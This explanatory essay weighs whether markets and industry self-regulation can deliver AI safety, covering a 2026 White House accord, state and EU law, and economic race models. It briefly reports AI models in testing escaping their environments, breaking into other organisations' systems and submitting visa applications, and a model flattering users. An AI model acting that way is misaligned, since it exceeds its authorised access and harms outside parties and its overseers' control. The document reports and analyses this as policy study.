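# Can market incentives and industry self-regulation deliver AI safety in time?

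## What the question is and who oversees AI safety today

AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether the harm comes from misuse, malfunction or people losing control of a system. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, make most of the decisions about it. They choose which dangers to test for, how long to test before a release, and which results would hold a model back. They make these choices while competing with one another and under little binding law. It is an open question whether customers, investors, insurers and the companies' own rules can produce adequate safety measures in time under those conditions. In the autumn of 2026, the US government took the position that the industry should police itself.

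### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump met the heads of the leading American AI companies at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (listed as SpaceX in later White House statements) signed a short text there called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the White House also calls the Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred term for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

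In the summer before the meeting, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta and OpenAI also disclosed testing incidents. In the best known of these, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

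The signatories promised four layers of controls and audits. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) gives the wording nearly in full. The September text had no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those dates.

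| Layer | What each company promised in September | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their makers intend) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
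| Internal team | Check that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and see that someone fixes the problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the same controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing an assessment |
| Board committee | Have an independent committee of directors receive reports from the teams and auditors, and see that someone fixes the problems | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

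The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices, and acknowledged that it might one day make sense to turn the four layers into law.

Nobody announced a way to enforce the accord, so a company that ignores it pays no fine and loses no licence. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the developers' "tremendous self-policing". He said he was leaving the job to the companies because the models are too complex for an outsider to come in and examine. This is an odd reason, because six companies promised that same day to bring in outside examiners, but it does raise a real difficulty about expertise.

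Reactions to the pact were split. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the matter as more or less settled, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the pact was only "a start". Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also called it a start. Londono (2026), of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the pact in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path toward a standard for self-regulation, but said it still leaves questions open.

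The administration has kept up some pressure since. In early October Trump announced the task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its first action was to tell the companies to report incidents, after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Still, nine weeks after the signing, the main thing the six had jointly produced under the accord was a timetable whose earliest deadline had not yet arrived.

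### Enough, in time, and visible

The question "Can the industry be trusted with safety?" combines three questions that can have different answers: whether companies will invest enough in safety, whether they will do so in time, and whether anyone outside the companies can tell.

Doubts about "enough" come mostly from two ideas in economics. The first is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the parties have no reason to count it. Suppose a restaurant's kitchen fan blows smoke into the flat upstairs. The owner will buy a better filter if the smoke bothers the diners, but perhaps not if it bothers only the neighbour. Hugging Face was in the neighbour's position when OpenAI's agents broke in. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who made the point more generally when discussing the accord, saying that the developers make unsafe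 decisions and the American people bear the costs.

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to keep anyone from using. A street lamp is a common example. If one household pays for it, the whole street gets light, so each household has a reason to wait for another to pay. Some AI safety work is like this. A company that publishes a reliable way to detect a model escaping its test environment helps every competitor but pays the full cost of the work itself.

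Neither idea covers everything called safety. If an AI system leaks the records of the bank that bought it, the harm falls on a paying customer who can complain, sue or leave, so ordinary commercial pressure should work fairly well. How far one trusts the market depends a good deal on how much of the danger one thinks falls on customers like the bank rather than on outsiders like the neighbour.

A company might spend generously on safety and still finish the work too late. If it releases a model in January and installs a filter on dangerous biology questions in March, people can use the model without the filter for two months. If it let people download the model, it cannot force the filter onto their copies. A company could also comply with the accord by hiring its auditor on 31 December, yet release several models before the auditor finished reviewing anything.

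A customer comparing two chatbots cannot see which one its maker tested properly. An outside audit is supposed to solve this, but the accord never defines who may carry one out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of an evaluator who accepts a narrow scope, tests what falls inside it and issues a favourable report, which customers then read as an endorsement of the whole system. The same evaluator might have helped design the controls. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them, but the accord does leave these rules out. It also has the auditor report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the findings. It is hard to see how the arrangement would give the public confidence, as the signatories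 wrote it would, if the public never reads the reports.

### Degrees of self-regulation

Self-regulation means that a company or an industry writes, applies and checks its own safety rules. It comes in degrees, and people who argue about whether it works often have different degrees in mind.

To return to the example of restaurant hygiene, suppose a café owner pins a cleaning checklist to the kitchen wall and ticks the boxes. This is self-regulation by a single company, and its effectiveness depends on the owner's conscience and fear of bad reviews. Now suppose the town's restaurants form an association that inspects its members and gives them a sticker for the window. The inspectors no longer work for the restaurant they inspect, but they depend on members' subscriptions, and a restaurant that dislikes its result can quit. Finally, suppose the city health department must approve the association's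 rules, can read its inspection reports, and can close a kitchen if the association won't. This is supervised self-regulation, in which the trade still does most of the work but a body with legal power oversees it.

Under the accord, companies largely regulate themselves. Each is responsible for the safety of its own technology, picks its own auditor and sets its own minimum standards. The regular meetings could grow into something like an industry association. The accord gives the task force no power to reject a company's standards or punish a company for breaking them, although the task force does summon the companies and set dates with them, as a government regulator might.

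### What binds a frontier developer now

Three kinds of rule apply to frontier developers as of December 2026, and the accord belongs to the middle kind.

The oversight closest to the engineering comes from the companies' own safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what safeguards they trigger. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. If tests suggest that a model could cross a set threshold, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, the company must add specified protections against misuse and theft before it goes further. The company sets the threshold, runs the test and judges the result. It can also rewrite the policy, as companies have done.

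Companies have also made voluntary commitments, which are public promises that carry no legal penalty if broken. The modern series began in July 2023, when seven companies made pledges to President Biden in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Two of the seven, Amazon and Microsoft, did not sign the 2026 accord.

Several more voluntary arrangements have appeared in the past year. An order Trump signed in mid-2026 offers developers a voluntary review of up to 30 days by national security agencies, which cannot approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August the administration and the companies agreed on a framework for such reviews but kept the details private. It also covers complaints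 from smaller developers. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft have signed the newest set of pledges, the ten Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting with King Charles III.

Binding law is the least developed of the three in the United States. No federal statute sets safety duties for frontier models in general. Trump opposes one, and House Speaker Mike Johnson described consensus in Congress as "elusive" at the end of September. Two states have acted.

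California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, they must alert the authorities within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report dangers. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

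The clause about following the framework lets the state punish a company for breaking its own policy. But the company still writes the policy, and may weaken it as long as it publishes the change and a justification. Duball reports that the lawyers bringing a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in already cite the law in arguing that the agents' autonomy is no defence.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It closely follows the Californian model. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and the attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion in September 2026, which is 30,000 times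 California's maximum fine for a single violation. Developers may well worry more about publicity and lawsuits than about the fines.

Both state laws could also lose their force, because the White House (2026) has proposed a framework that would override state AI laws. It was still a proposal in July.

The European Union has the heaviest penalties. Its AI Act imposes duties on anyone who offers a general-purpose model in Europe, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is an optional way to show compliance. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, assess risks before release, bring in independent outside evaluators in most cases and report serious incidents. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed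 only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, but the Act binds all of them. The European Commission's AI Office checks compliance. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion, far more than California's.

Neither state law requires a developer to hire an outside auditor. Of the American documents, only the accord does, and it has no penalties.

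The companies also disagree on how much more oversight they want. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared the companies' policy statements in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* and found that Anthropic asked for a public agency that could block a dangerous release, while Meta rejected any review before release. Meta's statement does not mention external audits, though Zuckerberg signed an accord that promises one.

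### Three positions

One camp holds that markets will supply safety, because customers, investors and insurers will not keep paying for systems they cannot trust. Another holds that competition and release deadlines outweigh those incentives, so each company does less safety work than it would if its rivals also waited. A third holds that self-regulation can work, provided a public body approves the rules and can punish companies that break them.

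## The case that markets will pay for safety

Few people think markets alone will make AI safe. The executives and policy writers closest to that view mostly want governments to enforce existing law and otherwise not interfere with developers. They reason that safety makes a product better, so companies that want to sell AI already have a reason to make it safe.

### Who holds this view

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, makes the boldest version of this case. On Joe Rogan's podcast in December 2025, he said that AI is getting safer as it gets stronger, because developers put new computing power into accuracy, as Ticong (2025) reports in *AI Isn’t Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia’s CEO Tells Rogan*. If that is right, innovation and safety hardly conflict. For example, a chatbot that checks its answer before replying is more useful and less likely to mislead anyone.

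Huang made a similar claim in July 2026 about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Fortune (2026) reports that he shared an open letter from 25 companies asking Washington to preserve them, and wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity, accelerate innovation and diffusion". That week he also called talk of human extinction "complete nonsense" in an interview for Axios's *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), and urged policymakers not to restrict AI over scenarios that have not happened. Nvidia sells more chips when AI development speeds up, so Huang has an obvious interest in making these arguments, though he could still be right.

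Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defends the more general principle of "permissionless innovation" in the institute's *Weekend Interview*. This means letting people build new things without asking for approval first. He calls the alternative, the precautionary principle, a "mother, may I" approach. The institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises his view as letting experiments proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, while targeted laws deal with specific abuses. Winter and Bullock write in *Radical Optionality* that this would limit the government to enforcing existing laws and helping the industry regulate itself through "soft law", such as guidance that carries no penalties.

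Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, who welcomed the September accord, holds a similar view. Writing in the Washington Examiner, he asked the administration to avoid rigid rules that could hold back AI "before its benefits are fully understood". But he does not trust private arrangements between the companies and the White House. *Cato's Londoño* (2026) records that when the administration kept its voluntary testing framework private in August, he asked how the public would know the models were safe if nobody outside could see the tests or the results. He also asked whether a developer that made a false safety claim would still be liable for the damage after the government had approved its model.

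In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) argues in detail against a central government regulator and proposes that private bodies compete to set and check technical standards. The government would authorise and oversee those bodies, so his proposal is closer to supervised self-regulation than to a pure market approach. His criticisms of regulators are still among the best arguments available to the market camp.

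### Buyers want systems that work

A business that uses AI pays for many of the system's mistakes, as a bank does when its AI system leaks its records. It should therefore pay more for a system that makes fewer mistakes, or switch to one. A developer that sees this will spend money on reducing mistakes for as long as the spending brings in more than it costs, even if neither the developer nor its customers care about safety for its own sake.

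Winter and Bullock doubt that market incentives are enough, but they grant in *Radical Optionality* that frontier developers have strong incentives to avoid catastrophic failures, which would ruin their reputations and invite a regulatory backlash.

The car industry offers evidence both ways. AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* describes how Ford promoted safety and then retreated. Henry Ford II reportedly grumbled about the Ford executive Robert McNamara: "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." Volvo bet that buyers would care about safety, and became one of the best-known car brands in the world. So customers may pay for safety, but a company can give up on promoting it before they do. Volvo also had the advantage that a seat belt protects the person who buys the car, whereas a softer bonnet that protects pedestrians would have been harder to sell. AI Frontiers wants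 public rewards to steer AI companies towards Volvo's choice, which suggests it has some doubt that they would make that choice unaided.

The best example within AI is training on human feedback. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed an early version in 2017, partly as safety research, because they wanted to give a system goals that nobody could write down as a formula. Ouyang and colleagues later applied it to language models in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022). They first trained a language model on good answers people had written. People then ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, they adjusted the first model to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

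The technique made the product much better. Raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Models trained this way also made up facts less often. OpenAI used the same general method for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022 and which became one of the fastest-growing consumer products ever. No law required OpenAI to use the technique or competitors to copy it, but they had a commercial reason to do so.

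Still, the technique sold because it made models do what people asked, which is only part of safety. Ouyang and colleagues found that when they explicitly asked for toxic text, the trained models' output was more toxic than GPT-3's. A more obedient model is also more useful to a customer with bad intentions. Users also reward things that are bad for them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively, and explained that it had given new weight to their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. User complaints helped bring about the withdrawal, so market pressure helped correct a problem it had partly caused.

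### Developers know their systems better than regulators do

A developer knows how it trained a model, what went wrong in testing and how millions of people use it, while a regulator knows only what the developer hands over, usually later. A regulator that writes safety rules with less information may demand useless work or miss the real danger. Supporters of the market approach conclude that developers should make the safety decisions because they know more. Trump gave roughly this reason for leaving the September accord to the companies.

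Ball adds that a regulator's ignorance tends to favour the industry. Officials who cannot judge a company's technical claims find it hard not to defer to the company. This can happen without corruption, simply through regular contact. Economists call the result regulatory capture, in which the regulated firms shape the rules. Supervising advanced AI will probably require new technology, and Ball doubts that governments would adopt it quickly enough. He also doubts that Congress would fund the work. He gives the example of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips. Those controls have had support from both parties, but when he wrote, the bureau was still underfunded and relied on outdated computer systems.

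He acknowledges that, by most accounts, the British and American AI safety institutes had hired capable people. So a government can get expertise when it tries, although it may not be able to keep it.

This argument is also in some tension with the one about buyers. If a national regulator with a technical staff cannot tell whether a model is safe, a travel agency surely can't either. The agency will notice bad answers about bookings, because those happen often and cost it money, but not that the model might help someone attack a power grid. Buyers can reward only the safety they can observe, which is presumably why Londono, who does not favor heavy regulation, objects to secret tests.

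### Many firms find good fixes sooner

Because nobody knows yet which safety methods will work best, supporters of the market approach want to let many companies try different ones. The R Street Institute's *Our Gutenberg Moment*, which draws on Thierer, predicts that solutions will come from decentralised experiments, especially in a market with many new entrants.

Suppose any one team has a one-in-ten chance of finding a good defence against a new kind of attack within a year. If ten teams pursue unrelated ideas, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9^10). If all ten pursue the same idea, the chance may be little better than 10 per cent. The benefit comes from variety, so a market in which everyone copies the leader gains less than the number of companies suggests.

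Once somebody finds a fix, it must also spread to other companies. Companies can copy what they see in a rival's product, but much safety work isn't visible there. Ball points out that developers who share such information directly risk violating antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. He therefore sees a role for an intermediary and says the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has begun to act as one.

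Huang's case for open-weight models is also relevant, since thousands of outsiders can study a downloaded model and look for flaws. But Ball notes that they can also remove its safeguards, often with very little computing power. In April 2025 he judged that the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risk, but warned that this could change with later models. Openness seems to help people find weaknesses but make safeguards harder to maintain, so whether it "strengthens safety" depends on which effect matters more for a given model.

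### Early rules may fix the wrong method in place

Laws take time to write and even longer to amend, so if legislators require today's best method, companies may have to keep using it after someone finds a better one. Voluntary commitments can change faster, as the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argued when it praised the Biden administration's agreements with AI companies.

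Ball gives the example of laws and proposals that single out models by features such as the amount of computation used in training. Developers then began to build "reasoning" models, which gain much of their ability from extra training after the main training run. Many of the older thresholds would not have covered these models, although they were plainly at the frontier. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold that legislators meant for the largest companies can also come to cover smaller ones, which may not be able to afford to comply.

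A costly rule may protect the large developers it was meant to restrain, because they can spread the cost of a compliance department over billions in revenue and a start-up cannot. In Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), Huang suggested that some companies raise safety concerns because these could help create regulations that favor them. Axios adds that critics say the same of the safety campaigns by Anthropic and OpenAI. Huang named neither company, and both are Nvidia customers.

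Ball is less worried about this, because technology companies have seldom lobbied in recent decades for rules to keep competitors out. He worries more about groups that stand to lose business to AI, such as lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies. A powerful central regulator would give them one place to lobby against it. For example, they might get a rule, in the name of safety, that a licensed professional must review any AI output that competes with the profession's work, which could protect their incomes.

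These are reasonable objections to detailed rules about methods. They are weaker against California's SB 53, because developers write their own frameworks under it. Its computing threshold could cover the wrong companies, but the law would not stop any of them from adopting a better technique.

### Tsoy's model of a supply chain

The argument about buyers is the easiest of the four to express mathematically. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a market with one model provider and several competing client firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. The chatbot occasionally gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which harms the agency. In the basic version of the analysis, the provider bears none of this harm directly, so it has a reason to improve safety only because clients will pay more for a safer model.

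The companies move in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each client bargains separately with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each client decides how much further safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The clients compete for customers by choosing how much to produce.

Everyone tries to maximise profit and can foresee how the others will respond, so Tsoy solves the problem backwards, starting with the competition for customers and ending with the provider's first decision.

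Each client's cost per unit sold, before the access fee, is

c = a + b/n^β

Here n is the amount of safety training data behind the client's version of the model. The term a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, including the cost of any accidents that more data cannot prevent. The term b sets the size of the extra cost from imperfect training, and β sets how quickly data reduce that cost. The formula's shape comes from scaling laws, regular patterns in how a model's errors fall as its training data grow.

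Suppose a and b are both €1 per booking and β is 0.5, so that n^β is the square root of n. With 100 units of data, the preventable accident cost is €1/10, or 10 cents per booking. Halving that to 5 cents requires a square root of 20, so the agency needs 400 units, four times as much data. Halving it again would take 1,600 units, and a stays at €1 however much data the agency has.

The provider needs even more data for the same effect, because its general data suit a travel agency less well than the agency's own. Tsoy writes the useful total as n = k + p^ρ, where k is the client's data, p is the provider's and ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5 and the provider supplies all the data, it needs 10,000 units to match 100 of the agency's own, and 160,000 to match 400. Halving the accident cost therefore takes sixteen times as much data. But the provider's work benefits every client at once.

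A client adds data until the last unit costs as much as it saves. Suppose our agency loses €100 in profit for every extra cent of cost per booking, and a unit of data costs €5. Tsoy's formula then gives a target of exactly 100 units. The agency would want 400 units only if it had eight times as much profit at stake, or if data were an eighth of the price. Safety spending in this model therefore rises with the profit at stake, but less than proportionally.

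If the provider supplies the equivalent of 60 of those 100 units, the agency buys only 40. If the provider raises its share to 80, the agency cuts back to 20 and the chatbot is no safer than before. The provider's extra work increases total safety only once it exceeds the level of safety the clients wanted anyway.

Tsoy's first main result is favourable to markets. Competition generally makes clients spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes bookings from its competitors. It ignores their loss, so it spends more than the agencies would agree on if they planned together. With five agencies whose services are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β still at 0.5, the formulas put each agency's data target about 76 per cent above the level that maximises industry profit, which lowers preventable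 accident costs by about 25 per cent.

More competition doesn't always mean more safety, because it also reduces each client's profit, and with it the money at stake when costs rise. With the same settings, going from two agencies to ten lowers each agency's target by about 42 per cent. With enough clients, the provider may make up for this, since it can earn fees from all of them for one round of training.

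The second, less favourable main result is that the provider may invest too little, because it pays the whole cost of its safety training and gets only part of the benefit. For example, training might cost €60,000 and save the agencies €100,000 between them. If bargaining lets the provider collect half the saving in higher fees, it would lose €10,000 and decide against the training, even though the provider and agencies together would have gained €40,000. The agencies could jointly pay for the training, but each negotiates its own fee, so nobody arranges it. Tsoy finds that the provider invests more when clients pay a flat subscription than when they pay for each unit of text, because the flat fee does not discourage use and leaves the provider with more of the gain.

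In Tsoy's model, an enforced minimum standard never reduces total safety investment, although a very strict one can make clients give up on AI or drive the provider out of the market. How existing liability is divided between provider and clients affects only the fees, because the provider passes its share on to clients. Total safety investment is generally lower when clients rely on an open-weight model, because they lose the provider's contribution. This is in tension with Huang's claim that open models strengthen safety, although Tsoy does not model outsiders finding flaws.

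"More than the industry's profit requires" is a low bar. Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents, though a version in an appendix includes it. Tsoy also assumes that clients are alike and that AI does not let one drive the others out of business. Above all, Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and considers only lower-impact errors that clients pay for and that more data steadily reduce.

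### What changes when the harm is catastrophic

Ball himself explains why this exclusion matters. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes him as writing that "market actors do not have great incentives to protect against catastrophic risks." He imagines a malicious user causing $5 trillion of damage with a model from Anthropic, which he values at $800 billion. Even if a court took everything the company has, 84 per cent of the damage would remain unpaid.

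Suppose a safeguard costs $2 billion and lowers the chance of that attack by one in a thousand. It would save the world $5 billion on average, so it is well worth buying. But it would save the company at most $800 million, so a company that cares only about profit would not buy it, even if the courts worked perfectly.

The argument about buyers therefore covers only some catastrophic risks. It applies when the same fix protects the customer and reduces a catastrophic risk. For example, a bank doesn't want an AI agent entering systems without permission, and the training that prevents this may also make it harder to lose control of a more powerful agent. The argument fails when the harm would fall on people other than the buyer. Customers won't cancel a subscription because a chatbot would have helped someone else make a pathogen, and some will be annoyed when an over-cautious filter blocks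 an honest biology question.

Developers' knowledge remains just as valuable, and perhaps more so, since few outsiders have studied the most dangerous abilities of unreleased models. But a company can understand a danger well and still have no financial reason to remove it. Any oversight should therefore draw on developers' expertise, but that doesn't mean developers should have the final word.

Trying many fixes helps with catastrophic risk as long as people can learn from tests. A developer can pay experts to attack its biology filter, then improve the filter before anyone gets hurt, but it can't release ten models with ten different safeguards to see which one ends in disaster. Thierer's approach deals with problems as they appear, which is fine if the first few are small. Variety also does little good if one careless company can harm everyone.

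The worry about early rules holds up best. Locking a poor defence into law would do more harm if the threat were engineered viruses than if it were booking errors. But this is a reason to write rules that can change. US Representative Liccardo proposes that a federal centre identify the industry's best safety practices and raise the required standard as competition improves them. Companies that kept up would be protected from some state liability. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) describes another scheme, in which governments set goals and licensed private bodies check whether companies meet them, though it does so under a heading about "illusions of independence".

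Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether a catastrophe is likely. If Huang is right that it is nonsense, then the errors in Tsoy's model are most of what matters and the market case is fairly strong. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economics teacher, argues that anyone who thinks smarter-than-human AI poses a significant existential risk should worry about where markets are leading, even if they normally champion them. Thierer's principle also leaves room for this concern, since a statement of the permissionless approach in the Living Library makes an exception where there is a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society. Ball thinks frontier AI already calls for more than the market provides, and that any sound system must make developers bear at least some of the costs they impose on others.

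## The case that competition and deadlines work against safety and accountability

Ball's calculation about a $5 trillion attack involves one company deciding alone what to spend on safety. Competition can make that decision worse, and critics of leaving safety to the industry make two arguments from this. The economic argument is that rival companies may all rush to release a product even though each would prefer that everyone waited. The political argument is that once a rival's release date sets the timetable, a few executives decide quickly and privately how much danger the public will face, with profits at stake.

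People often argue together that competition makes AI less safe and that its developers aren't accountable to the public, but either argument could be right without the other. If the heads of the largest labs secretly agreed to test every new model for an extra year, and kept their word, the rush would end, but a handful of unelected people would still be deciding for everyone else. A country could also vote in a referendum to race ahead of its rivals, which would be a public decision but might still be reckless.

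### Racing to the precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out an early mathematical version of the economic argument in "Racing to the precipice", circulated in 2013 and published in a journal in 2016. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses how careful to be. Care slows a team down, so its speed is its skill minus its care, and the fastest team wins. The winner's care is also the probability that its system is safe, so care of 0.3 means a 30 per cent chance of safety and a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

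Teams in the model also care who wins, and a parameter called enmity measures how much. A team with an enmity of zero is as happy with a rival's safe success as with its own, while a team with an enmity of one considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, the leader is ahead by 0.3, and a team's level of care is the chance of a good result if it wins. If enmity is 1, the leader can choose a level of care of at most 0.3 without giving the other team a reason to overtake it. If the leader chose 0.5, the other team could choose slightly less than 0.2, win the race, and have almost a 20 per cent chance of a good result, which it prefers to certain defeat. If enmity is only 0.5, the trailing team gains less by overtaking, so the leader can raise its care to 0.6. The winning system is therefore more dangerous when the race is closer and more hostile.

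Armstrong and his co-authors found that adding teams can also raise the danger and, more surprisingly, so can giving teams more information. Teams that know one another's skill take bigger risks because they can see exactly how much caution they must give up to win. This somewhat complicates the case for making labs more open, though the finding applies to openness about capabilities, not to sharing the results of safety tests.

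The model leaves out customers, courts and safety tests, and in it, being careful always means going slower. Economists have since added some of the missing features.

### Two labs and a release date

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms deciding when to release a technology that may be unsafe, over two periods. A firm that releases in the first period finds out at once whether its technology is safe. If it is, the firm keeps selling it in the second period. If it isn't, there is a catastrophe, and the firm is liable for some of the damage and withdraws the product. A firm that waits spends the first period testing, and releases in the second only if it still thinks the product is safe enough. If only one firm releases in the first period and its product is safe, it has a first-mover advantage and keeps more than half of the market in the second.

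A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the rush happens. Two labs, A and B, have built their systems the same way, so either both systems are safe or neither is. There is a 20 per cent chance they are unsafe. The later market is worth 100 in total, and a lab that waits can run a test that shows for certain whether its system is safe.

- If both wait, they share the later market when the test comes out well, and each expects 0.8 × 50 = 40.
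- Releasing early brings in an extra 10 if the system is safe and costs 100 in liability if it is not. On average that is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, a loss of 12.
- If only one lab releases early, it takes 80 of the later market and expects 0.8 × 80 − 12 = 52. Its rival takes 20 and expects 0.8 × 20 = 16.
- If both release early, they share the later market again, and each expects 40 − 12 = 28.

| | B waits | B releases early |
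|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 40, B gets 40 | A gets 16, B gets 52 |
| **A releases early** | A gets 52, B gets 16 | A gets 28, B gets 28 |

A does better by releasing early whether B waits (52 against 40) or also releases early (28 against 16). B reasons the same way, so both release early and get 28 each, when they could each have had 40 by waiting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the real labs in July, reporting that none of them could risk slowing down alone.

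Both labs in this example are run by intelligent people who care about the danger and know the odds. The test is perfect and free, and releasing early loses money in itself. Each lab still rushes to protect its share of the later market.

To stop this, a court must do more than make early release unprofitable. In the example, any liability above 40 makes it unprofitable, since 0.2 × 40 cancels the 8 that early sales bring in on average. But a lone early releaser also gains 30 of the later market, which is worth 0.8 × 30 = 24 on average. Expected liability must therefore outweigh 8 + 24 = 32 to deter early release, and it does so only once liability reaches 160. Between 40 and 160, both labs will release a product early at a loss.

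The example also makes each lab bear the whole early loss when both rush. In the full model, Choi and colleagues have the labs split the early market and its losses, so each would end up with 34 instead of 28. Each lab then loses less when both rush, and a rush remains possible with liability anywhere between 160 and 280. If liability is 200, a lab that expects its rival to wait gets 40 by waiting and 32 by rushing, so it waits. If it expects its rival to rush, it gets 16 by waiting and 24 by rushing, so it rushes. Both labs waiting and both labs rushing are therefore stable outcomes, and the labs' beliefs about each other determine which one happens. Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome a race driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out.

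Labs are more likely to rush when they use similar technology. Being first matters most when the rival's product also turns out to be safe, because otherwise the lab has no rival to share the later market with. If the two labs' risks were independent, the chance that both systems are safe would fall from 80 to 64 per cent, and a liability of 136 would be enough to stop a lab from rushing alone. The variety of methods that supporters of the market approach value could therefore also make labs less likely to rush. But the paper points out that AI developers have been converging on a small set of common methods.

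The first remedy Choi and colleagues propose is to set liability so that a firm's share of the harm matches its share of the benefit. If customers gain as much from a safe product as the firm earns, for instance, the firm should pay for half the damage from an unsafe one. This aligns the two firms' combined interests with society's, but it doesn't stop them racing each other. To address the race, Choi and colleagues suggest shrinking the first-mover advantage, perhaps through public support for open-weight models, and giving academics more computing power so that they can try other methods. Where such measures fall short, they see a case for direct rules based on risk, like the EU's AI Act. If Tsoy is right, though, support for open-weight models could lower total safety investment.

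### When each lab waits for the other

The same model can also produce delay instead of a rush. If two technologies share a risk, a lab can learn whether its own is safe by watching what happens to its rival's. When tests are poor, this information is valuable, so each lab may hold back in the hope that the other will go first.

Suppose the technology is 60 per cent likely to be unsafe, and a test catches the danger about 77 per cent of the time. The market is worth 100 in each period, an accident costs 100, and there is almost no first-mover advantage. If one lab goes first, it loses 20 on average in the first period and earns about 20 in the second, so it roughly breaks even. Its rival enters only if there is no accident, and earns about 20 without taking that risk. If both wait and rely on their own tests, each earns 8. Together the labs would earn about 20 if one went first and only 16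 if both waited, but neither wants to go first.

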